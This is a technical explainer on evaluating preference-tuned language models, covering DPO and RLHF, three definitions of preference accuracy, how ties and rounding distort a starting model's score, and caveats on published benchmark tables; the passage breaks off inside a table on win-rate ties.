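# How to evaluate and report preference-tuned language models

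## What preference tuning does and what its results claim

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a judgment about which response is better. Much of the method's appeal is that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

Preference tuning usually follows two other training stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses of the kind the developer wants. Preference tuning normally starts from the resulting model.

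### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The documentation of a widely used training library, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, gives a toy example: the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Real pairs can be paragraphs long, and their labels come from different sources. In the Helpful and Harmless dataset of the AI company Anthropic, people picked the better of two replies at the end of each of 170,000 dialogues. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, made some of their pairs without human labellers. They sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, the developers of Olmo 3 and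 SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The "chosen" label can therefore mean little more than that a larger model wrote the response.

Developers split their data into three sets before training. The model learns from the preference pairs in the training set. Developers hold out the validation set from training and use it to choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop. They score the model on the test set, which is also held out, only after those choices are final. A score on data used to choose a setting tends to be too high, because the chosen setting did best partly by luck.

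### Reward model and reinforcement learning

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, the developer trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses and r for the reward. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ is then

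$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

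Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model (the field calls it the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The quantity that it maximises has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

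Here π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities π_θ assigns to responses differ from those π_ref assigns. The objective penalizes this divergence because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce odd responses that score well but read badly, or to give only a few stock answers.

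### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective. For any reward function, the policy that maximises it has an exact form: take the reference model's probability of each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

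$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, and too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains, β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

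$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset, much as in supervised learning. The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint enters through the reference model in the ratios.

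Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and that tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the gap between them is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. If tuning had instead lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 7, the gap and the loss would be the same, but the model would be about seven times less likely than before to produce the response that people preferred. This happens in practice, and Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

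The coefficient β sets how close the tuned model stays to the reference model. A small β lets it move further away, and it can then over-optimize, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject. Under the formula, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the tuned model to shift the log-odds between the two responses by 10 if β is 0.1, and by 100 if β is 0.01. Training with a small β therefore keeps changing the model well after training with a large β would have largely stopped.

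DPO took a few months to catch on, while researchers found suitable data and learning rates. Lambert recounts that it spread quickly from late 2023, through open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 and later Llama 3 Instruct. Dozens of variants followed, most with a small change to the loss, and each came with a results table.

### Four claims

A paper on preference tuning may claim that the tuned model fits held-out preferences better, that its own responses are better, that one training method beats another, or that nothing else got worse. Papers often treat these claims as one. SimPO, Meng and colleagues' variant, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward. They write in their introduction that it ranks held-out pairs more accurately, which "in turn translates to a better policy model". One of their experiments weakens that link. SimPO has a setting,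 γ, for the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. As they raised γ, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of the model's own responses rose and then fell.

Testing how well a model fits held-out preferences requires only preference pairs that were left out of training. The evaluator scores both responses in each pair with the model, before and after tuning, and counts how often the chosen response scores higher. This takes little compute because the model generates no text, but the score can be defined in several ways, which can give different results.

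To test whether the model's own responses are better, evaluators have it answer new prompts and compare its answers with other responses. They usually report the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to the one it is compared with. Rafailov and colleagues had their models summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0 (the temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is).

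A claim that one method beats another is about training recipes, and a single model from each recipe is weak evidence for it. A fair comparison gives both methods the same starting model, the same pairs and a comparable search for good settings. It also needs several training runs of each method, since runs differ by chance, and a paired test over the same prompts. Results for SimPO against DPO, for example, have varied between studies and models. On Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, Meng and colleagues found SimPO 3.8 points ahead in length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for longer answers. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed the same training set-up and reported a lead of 0.5 points on that base model. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, it reported SimPO 0.4 points behind.

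Lambert holds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, and the results in *SimPO* fit his view. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already tuned by an undisclosed procedure, scored 26.0 before Meng and colleagues tuned it further. The weaker starting model, which they had fine-tuned themselves, reached only 22.0 with the best of their methods.

Checking the remaining claim, that nothing else got worse, requires testing both the starting model and the tuned model on abilities that the preference data did not target. It also requires deciding in advance how large a loss is acceptable, because a small test can miss a drop. Meng and colleagues found that the tuned models kept nearly all of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models tuned with almost every method scored lower than before in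 at least one set-up.

### A typical results table

Most papers on DPO variants present their main result as a table with one row per training method and columns for three benchmarks of open-ended answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, and both measure win rates against a fixed opponent. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The rows below are Meng and colleagues' results for the Llama 3 base model. R-DPO adds a term to DPO that discourages unnecessary length, and KTO learns from single responses instead of pairs.

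| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 |

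The table omits much of the information needed to support its most obvious reading, that SimPO wins, even when that information appears elsewhere in the paper.

The table ranks methods indirectly. Instead of comparing SimPO's outputs with DPO's, it compares every model's outputs with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Against these opponents, even the best model in the table loses roughly four in five comparisons.

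The judge matters at least as much. The MT-Bench columns are labelled by judge, and the order changes between them. KTO scores below SimPO under GPT-4 Turbo and slightly above it under GPT-4, though Meng and colleagues warn that gaps this small may be chance. The Arena-Hard results are more worrying. OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged them, so Qu and colleagues rescored the released models with GPT-4.1. SimPO got 20.1 and DPO 16.3, not far from their old scores, but the starting model went from 3.3 to 26.4, above every tuned model. Qu and colleagues conclude only that results under the old and new judges may not be comparable, though some other difference in the set-up could also explain so large a jump for one model. They left Arena-Hard out of their main table but kept AlpacaEval 2, which the retired model also judged in the *SimPO* protocol. They say they followed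 that protocol, but they don't name a judge in their description of the AlpacaEval 2 runs.

The table also doesn't show how thoroughly anyone searched for good settings. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, which is more than many papers do, but their listed search ranges allow up to 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. For DPO they tried β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Within that range, Qu and colleagues saw DPO's length-controlled win rate fall from 19.2 to 8.7. At a β of 0.8 it was 6.6, about the same as the starting model's 6.8, because so large a β hardly lets the model change. A new method can therefore beat DPO by ten points because DPO was run with a poorly chosen β.

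Reported results also depend on the data used to select the best settings. Meng and colleagues report the best performance of each baseline, which they must have selected using some dataset. If they used AlpacaEval 2, its prompts served as a validation set and the reported scores are inflated. Qu and colleagues write that they narrowed down their own method's settings on a separate part of the Anthropic data before the main evaluation.

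Sampling temperature is also missing. Meng and colleagues used 0.9 for the Llama 3 rows on AlpacaEval 2. They chose it by trying five values with DPO, then applied it to all methods. That is fair to DPO, but possibly less fair to a method that does best at another temperature. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO was far more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and that its performance could drop to that of the untuned model.

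Each cell in the main table holds one number, with no error bar or count of training runs. Meng and colleagues put standard deviations for AlpacaEval 2 and confidence intervals for Arena-Hard in an appendix. The main table also has no columns for held-out preferences or other abilities. The capability tests are in an appendix too, so the main table doesn't show that the maths scores fell.

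## Three measures called preference accuracy

Papers report a model's fit to held-out preferences as an accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. They compute the score in at least three ways, and on the same pairs a model can have high accuracy with one score and accuracy below 50% with another.

Write y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one and |y| for the number of tokens in a response. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which

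$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} > \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Ranking accuracy is the share for which

$$\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) > \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

and length-normalised ranking accuracy is the share for which

$$\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) > \frac{1}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

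Reward accuracy, in this form, compares DPO's implicit rewards. It depends on how tuning changed the two probabilities, whatever they were to begin with. Since β multiplies both sides, it has no effect on the comparison once training is over. Ranking accuracy uses only the tuned model's own probabilities. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so longer responses tend to get lower ones, and the length-normalised version compensates by averaging the log-probability per token. (Equal scores need a rule of their own, which the next section covers.)

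After RLHF, reward accuracy describes the separate reward model, while ranking accuracy describes the policy. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability per token, so its reward accuracy equals its length-normalised ranking accuracy. A table that lists reward accuracy for both SimPO and DPO therefore compares two different quantities.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −50. The tuned model gives them −61 and −55.

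| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.1 × (−61 + 60) = −0.1 | 0.1 × (−55 + 50) = −0.5 | Chosen |
| Log-probability | −61 | −55 | Rejected |
| Log-probability per token | −61 / 40 = −1.525 | −55 / 20 = −2.75 | Chosen |

Reward accuracy and length-normalised ranking accuracy count this pair as right, while ranking accuracy counts it as wrong. The chosen response became about 2.7 times less likely. Reward accuracy still counts the pair as right only because the rejected response became about 148 times less likely. The probability taken from these two responses went to other responses, and none of the measures shows whether those are any good.

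Before tuning, the pair was already in the wrong order by log-probability but in the right order by per-token average (−1.5 and −2.5). An evaluator who reports length-normalised accuracy only after tuning would credit the training with a correct ranking that the starting model already had.

### Scores with and without the reference model

Results on published models show how much the choice of measure can matter. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors without being affected by differences in style, scored DPO models trained on four preference datasets. Their accuracies were 62.1%, 59.9%, 58.8% and 57.5% with the reference model, and 54.4%, 53.6%, 44.6% and 47.8% without it. On the same pairs, two of the four models fell from clearly above chance to below it. *RewardBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, also reports clear drops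 across ten DPO models when it leaves out the reference model.

Developers don't always document which reference model they used, so evaluators sometimes can't compute reward accuracy. *Reward Auditor* (2025) handles this by setting the missing reference probability to 1 for every response. The implicit reward then depends only on the tuned model's probability, so what the table calls reward accuracy is ranking accuracy. A leaderboard that does this for only some models mixes the two measures in one column.

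### Low ranking accuracy in tuned models

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It can stay low after DPO, even though DPO's loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured it for open models of up to 7 billion parameters, using about 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets. These included Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons. The tuned models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Tülu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT, and most had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Reference models also did poorly on every dataset except one synthetic set, and fine-tuning them on the chosen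 responses barely helped.

The 60% figure needs some care, because it pools tests of different difficulty. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model put all four of its responses in the right order, which random guessing achieves once in 24 tries. Their results on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with rated responses, are easier to read:

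| Model | Ranking accuracy (%) | Idealized, median (%) | Length-normalised ranking accuracy (%) | Idealized, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

For all four models, dividing by length raises accuracy from below chance to slightly above it. Length probably explains much of that difference, since chosen responses are usually longer. But Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample text from length-normalised probabilities, so a model can rank pairs well by that score and still generate text according to a different one.

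The idealized columns show what perfect training would achieve. Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, perfect training makes the gap between the implicit rewards equal to the log-odds of α. Rearranging gives the probabilities of the ideal model π*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

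Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds 1. In the worked example, the reference model makes the rejected response e¹⁰ times more likely, so with β at 0.1 the odds α/(1−α) must exceed e, which means more than 73% of raters must prefer the chosen response. If only 60% did, a model that optimized DPO's objective perfectly would still rank the pair wrongly. With β at 0.01, 52.5% would be enough. Because the threshold depends on β, the table gives medians over a range of β values.

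Measured against those medians, the shortfall runs from 19 to 59 percentage points. I would expect it to be somewhat overstated.

The formula uses α for the whole population, but a small panel that votes unanimously gives an α of 1, which implies infinite odds. Chen and colleagues replaced such values with a number just below 1, though a larger panel would probably have disagreed more. Even so, a ranking accuracy of 42% is far from any result the objective is designed to produce.

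### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

The reference model largely decides which pairs end up in the right order. Let c be the log of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities for the rejected and the chosen response, so that c is positive when the reference model has the pair wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

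In the worked example c is 10, so the loss on that pair must fall to 0.31 before the ranking changes. The loss starts at 0.69, as it does for every pair, and tuning has brought it to 0.51, almost half the required drop, without changing the ranking. If c were 50, as it easily can be for two long responses, the loss would have to fall to 0.007. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its reward gap grows, so the last part of the drop is the slowest.

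To see how often rankings flip, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each on the Helpful and Harmless data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they show in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Many more flipped only after the model had begun to overfit. The experiment covers one dataset and models that are small by today's standards, but the inequality holds for a DPO model of any size.

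The later paper *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists the difficulty of correcting wrong rankings among DPO's known limitations. It also describes a common remedy for falling probabilities of chosen responses, which is to add a supervised loss on those responses to the DPO loss.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small synthetic example showing that DPO can reverse a preference. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, so making the first response more likely makes the second less likely. The training data has 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only 5 for each other pairing. DPO ends with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which makes the best response the least likely. If every label follows the true rewards, this model still orders 50 of the 60 comparisons correctly, a ranking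 accuracy of 83%. Its average reward is 0.89, lower than the 1.0 from choosing at random. With 10 comparisons per pairing, DPO puts the best response first and the average reward rises to 1.17.

### Accuracy and the quality of responses

Chen and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy alongside win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Early in DPO training, both measures rose. As the model's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They found a similar pattern when they trained nine models with the reference model's term in the loss scaled by factors from 0 to 2. The prompts came from the training data and the model was small, so the measures may start to diverge at a different point in other models. However, Meng and colleagues' experiment with SimPO's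 margin also produced the divergence.

Chen and colleagues write that they "do not advocate for ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality". They studied it because the designers of many preference-tuning methods aimed to improve it. But they consider it more relevant in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive text sampled from the tuned model, not from its ratio to the reference model. They also note that a model can classify preference pairs well without writing well.

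In an extreme case, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new graphs, the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but the model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them. This is possible because a reward gap needs only a limited rise in the relative probability of the right answer. If the reference model gives correct answers a probability of one in a trillion, multiplying that by a thousand makes the model a good classifier, but it will still almost never generate a correct answer.

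High accuracy doesn't require preference tuning. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) reports length-normalised ranking accuracy for Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from *RewardBench*, ranging from 61.5% for the smallest base model to 77.1% for the largest instruction-tuned one. The 7-billion-parameter base model reached 72.6%, far above the 54% that Zephyr-7B-DPO reached on AlpacaFarm, but such a comparison can mislead, largely because the pairs differ. Li's accuracy figures were high on code and lower on refusals and adversarial prompts, so a different mix would have produced a different total. Li also warns that "likelihood is not preference", since a common style or format can make a response more probable.

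### Implicit rewards and separate reward models

Reward accuracy is more directly useful when the DPO model serves as a reward model, for example to label new pairs for another round of training. The natural comparison is then with a separate reward model, usually the same kind of network with an added layer that outputs a score.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained separate and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training source, where the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other sources, it was more accurate in more than 90%. Across five settings with such pairs, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 points at worst. Lin and colleagues then used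 each kind to label data for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's. A few points of accuracy on unfamiliar pairs may therefore matter considerably in later training, though this result comes from one small model.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model at every model size, even on the validation set of the data they trained on, human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used Pythia models of three sizes, with four runs each, and trained both methods with the same learning rate and order of examples. The separate reward models reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%. Many of the validation pairs are also unfamiliar,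 since the validation set compares summaries from 241 pairings of models, against 47 in the training set. This makes the result easier to reconcile with those of Lin and colleagues. The shared learning rate may also have suited one method better. Huang and colleagues suspect that DPO's reward is harder to change because it requires shifting the probabilities of many tokens, while a reward model can adjust a single output. They also saw the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses generally fall together, as in the worked example.

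Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on specific wording. In one experiment, they wrote four responses that agreed with a statement, labeled as chosen, and four that disagreed, labeled as rejected. After training, both kinds of reward were 100% accurate on those responses. On paraphrases, the separate reward model stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward fell to about 2%, ranking nearly every pair the wrong way. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of a response, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward rises only when particular tokens become more likely, which can make other suitable tokens in the same position less likely.

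Their tests on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters showed a milder form of the same weakness when they paraphrased or translated the responses in UltraFeedback. When they moved from chat to maths and code, however, the implicit reward did as well or better. The apparent conflict with Lin and colleagues may arise because most of the unfamiliar data in that earlier study was still chat or summarisation, where new wording may be the main change. In *RM-Bench*, the implicit reward of DPO models also beat separate reward models trained on the same preference data when the reference model was available.

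In the most recent comparison, by contrast, a separate reward model did better than a DPO model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 test items, each with four responses in different styles and prompts that make one style the right choice. For the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that suits teenagers. The separate reward model from Tülu 3 8B picked the better of two responses 62.7% of the time, and the DPO model from the same family 55.4%. When choosing the best of four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. Language models wrote the prompts and responses. The responses in each pair differ only in style, so the result covers only preferences about style.

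Zhou and Li also tried scoring responses by their summed log-probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each token weighted 7% less than the one before. This method uses no reference model and no preference pairs of its own. It reached 61.3% accuracy, about 6 points above the Tülu DPO model, although the first few dozen tokens almost entirely determine the score. The underlying models differ, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the score itself is better. Readers can learn little from an "accuracy" figure without the formula behind it.

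A separate reward model seems safer for judging chat responses unlike those in the training data, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two.

### Which claims each measure can support

Reward accuracy can support the claim that a DPO model has learned to tell chosen from rejected responses in pairs like those in the holdout. It is the relevant measure if the model will label new data. It can't show an improvement over the starting model, because the two models are identical before training and every implicit reward is therefore zero.

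Evaluators can test whether tuning made the model fit held-out preferences better by measuring ranking accuracy, or its length-normalised version, before and after tuning. Ranking accuracy is based on the probabilities the model samples from, but it penalises long responses. The length-normalised version removes most of that penalty, but it is based on a score that the model doesn't sample from. Both use the same log-probabilities, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation.

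Any of the measures can show that one training method fits preferences better than another, if the evaluator applies the same formula to both on the same pairs. Scoring each method with its own reward doesn't meet that condition. A method with higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily produce better responses, as the Hamiltonian cycles and the falling win rates show.

A model can do well on all three measures and still have gotten worse in other ways. If the log-probability of the rejected response in the worked example had fallen to −75 instead of −55, all three would have counted the pair as correct, even though tuning made the chosen response less likely. Evaluators can at least reveal this drop by reporting the average log-probability of the chosen responses before and after tuning.

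## Ties and the reference model's score

A table of reward accuracies may include the starting model as its first row to show how much tuning added. With DPO, when the reference model is a copy of the starting model, every pair ties, so the starting model's score depends only on how the evaluator counts ties.

### Why every pair ties

Before training, π_θ and π_ref are the same model, so for any response y

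$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log 1 = 0$$

The gap between any two implicit rewards is therefore also zero, so the DPO loss on every pair is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693. A forecaster who gave each response a 50% chance of being preferred would get the same loss.

TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the DPO Trainer, uses the initial model as the reference unless the developer supplies another, so the tie occurs by default. TRL also has an option to mix the current model into the reference model at a set interval, which is 512 steps by default. Reward accuracy computed after such an update reflects the change from the mixed model rather than from the starting model.

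### A starting score of 0, 50 or 100%

Let W be the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, T the share of tied pairs, and c the credit for a tie. Accuracy is then W + cT. For the starting model, W is 0 and T is 1, so its accuracy is c.

Hugging Face defines TRL's accuracy metric as the proportion of examples in which the chosen response's reward is "higher than" the rejected one's. The Hugging Face page for an early version of the library has the sign ">" in the same place. Under this strict rule a tie earns nothing. Suppose that a tuned model reaches 62% with no ties:

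| Credit for a tie | Starting model | Tuned model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("higher than") | 0% | 62% | +62 points |
| Half | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Full ("greater or equal") | 100% | 62% | −38 points |

If the evaluator leaves ties out, the starting model has no score at all, because no pairs remain.

Chen and colleagues give ties full credit in ranking accuracy, which they define with "greater or equal", but not in reward accuracy, which they define with a strict inequality. The choice hardly matters for ranking accuracy, since two different responses almost never have exactly the same probability. But applying the ranking-accuracy definition to implicit rewards would give an untouched model a perfect score. A script that always lists the chosen response first and picks the first when scores are equal would do the same.

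None of the three changes measures what the model learned. The starting model's row would be the same if someone swapped every chosen and rejected label, or replaced the model with one that had random weights. It contains no information about the starting model's preferences, because the implicit reward subtracts them. With d for the gap between the two implicit rewards,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{d}{\beta}$$

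The first term on the right is the starting model's own ranking of the pair, and reward accuracy uses only the sign of d. The tuned model's 62% therefore already measures change, because it is the share of pairs in which tuning shifted the odds towards the chosen response. Anyone who subtracts a score for the starting model is trying to remove its preferences a second time.

### What to put in the row

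Chance is the simplest replacement baseline. If tuning had moved the odds in a random direction on each pair, reward accuracy would be about 50%, so 62% is 12 points above chance. Giving ties half credit produces the same figure, but chance is easier to justify because it doesn't depend on a rule for ties.

Chance can be too low a baseline, though. Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, so a rule that always picks the longer response can beat chance. The evaluator can compute this rule's accuracy from the text alone. If the rule is right on 60% of the holdout, the tuned model beats it by only 2 points and may have learned little beyond a preference for longer responses.

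To find out whether tuning improved the starting model's own preferences, the evaluator should compare ranking accuracy before and after. Ranking accuracy could rise only from 45% to 49% while reward accuracy is 62%, because DPO can move most pairs in the right direction without moving many of them far enough to change their order. The starting model may well score below 50% even after SFT on the chosen responses because, as Chen and colleagues point out, this training gives the model no information about how the two responses compare. Readers need the starting model's ranking accuracy, which a row of zeros doesn't show.

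The starting model's held-out loss is worth reporting, unlike its reward accuracy, because it is log 2 (about 0.69) under every tie rule and a tuned model can do worse. The loss on a single pair is below log 2 exactly when the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, but the average loss can exceed log 2 even when the model ranks most pairs correctly. Suppose the chosen response's implicit reward is 0.1 higher than the rejected response's on 62% of pairs and 0.5 lower on the other 38%. The average loss is then 0.77, because the gaps are larger on the pairs the model gets wrong.

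### Rounding, dropout and the first logged value

The ties are exact only if both models return identical log-probabilities. Dropout would prevent this because it switches off random parts of a network during training, so two copies of the same model give different outputs. Hugging Face's TRL library disables dropout in both models by default. It also computes in bf16 by default, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Low precision alone doesn't break a tie, because identical calculations round in the same way.

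The risk is greater when the two calculations differ. TRL has an option, off by default, to compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and the developer can choose a larger batch size for that step. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result.

Similar precision problems occur in reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* describes a set-up in which one program generates text in bf16 and another does the training, which creates a mismatch if the trainer uses a different precision. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a troubleshooting page for another training library, describes a component that stored values in bf16, which the trainer later used to recompute probabilities in 32 bits. The ratio of new to old probabilities should have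 averaged about 1 at the first step, but was consistently lower. Neither case involves DPO, but stored reference probabilities could cause the same kind of error there.

Once rounding errors break the ties, the strict rule no longer gives the reference model a score of 0%. If the errors favor each response equally often, the score is about 50%, and the apparent gain in the example drops from 62 points to 12 with no change in either model. If the errors are biased in the same direction at every token, they add up over long responses, and the score partly reflects length.

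Rounding can also create ties. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers, so log-probabilities of −300.4 and −300.9 both become −300. Evaluators can avoid this by storing log-probabilities in 32 bits. Truncation can create ties too. TRL by default keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response together, so if the prompt alone is that long, there is no response left to score. Unless someone filters out such a pair, it will tie throughout training, and the strict rule will always count it as an error.

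The first accuracy in a training log is not the starting model's score either. By default, TRL's trainer logs every ten steps, without a separate entry for the first step, and runs no evaluation before training. The first logged loss is an average over ten steps, and only the first of them uses the starting model. If the trainer averages accuracy the same way, the ties are exact, and the model is right on half the pairs in the other nine steps, the first logged accuracy will be 45%. At the default batch size on one device, that figure covers 80 pairs, all from the training set.

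Developers who want a value for step zero can turn on an evaluation at the start of training. Its accuracy will depend on the tie rule, but its loss should be 0.693 and its average reward gap should be zero. This evaluation is also a quick check on the set-up, because a clear departure from either value means that the reference model is not a copy of the starting model or that the calculations for the two models differ.

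### Ties between generated responses

Ties also affect win rates, where a judge compares two generated responses and may prefer neither. Suppose a tuned model has 20 wins, 10 losses and 70 ties against its starting model on 100 prompts.

| Rule | Calculation | Tuned model | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of all prompts | 20 / 100 | 20% | 10% |
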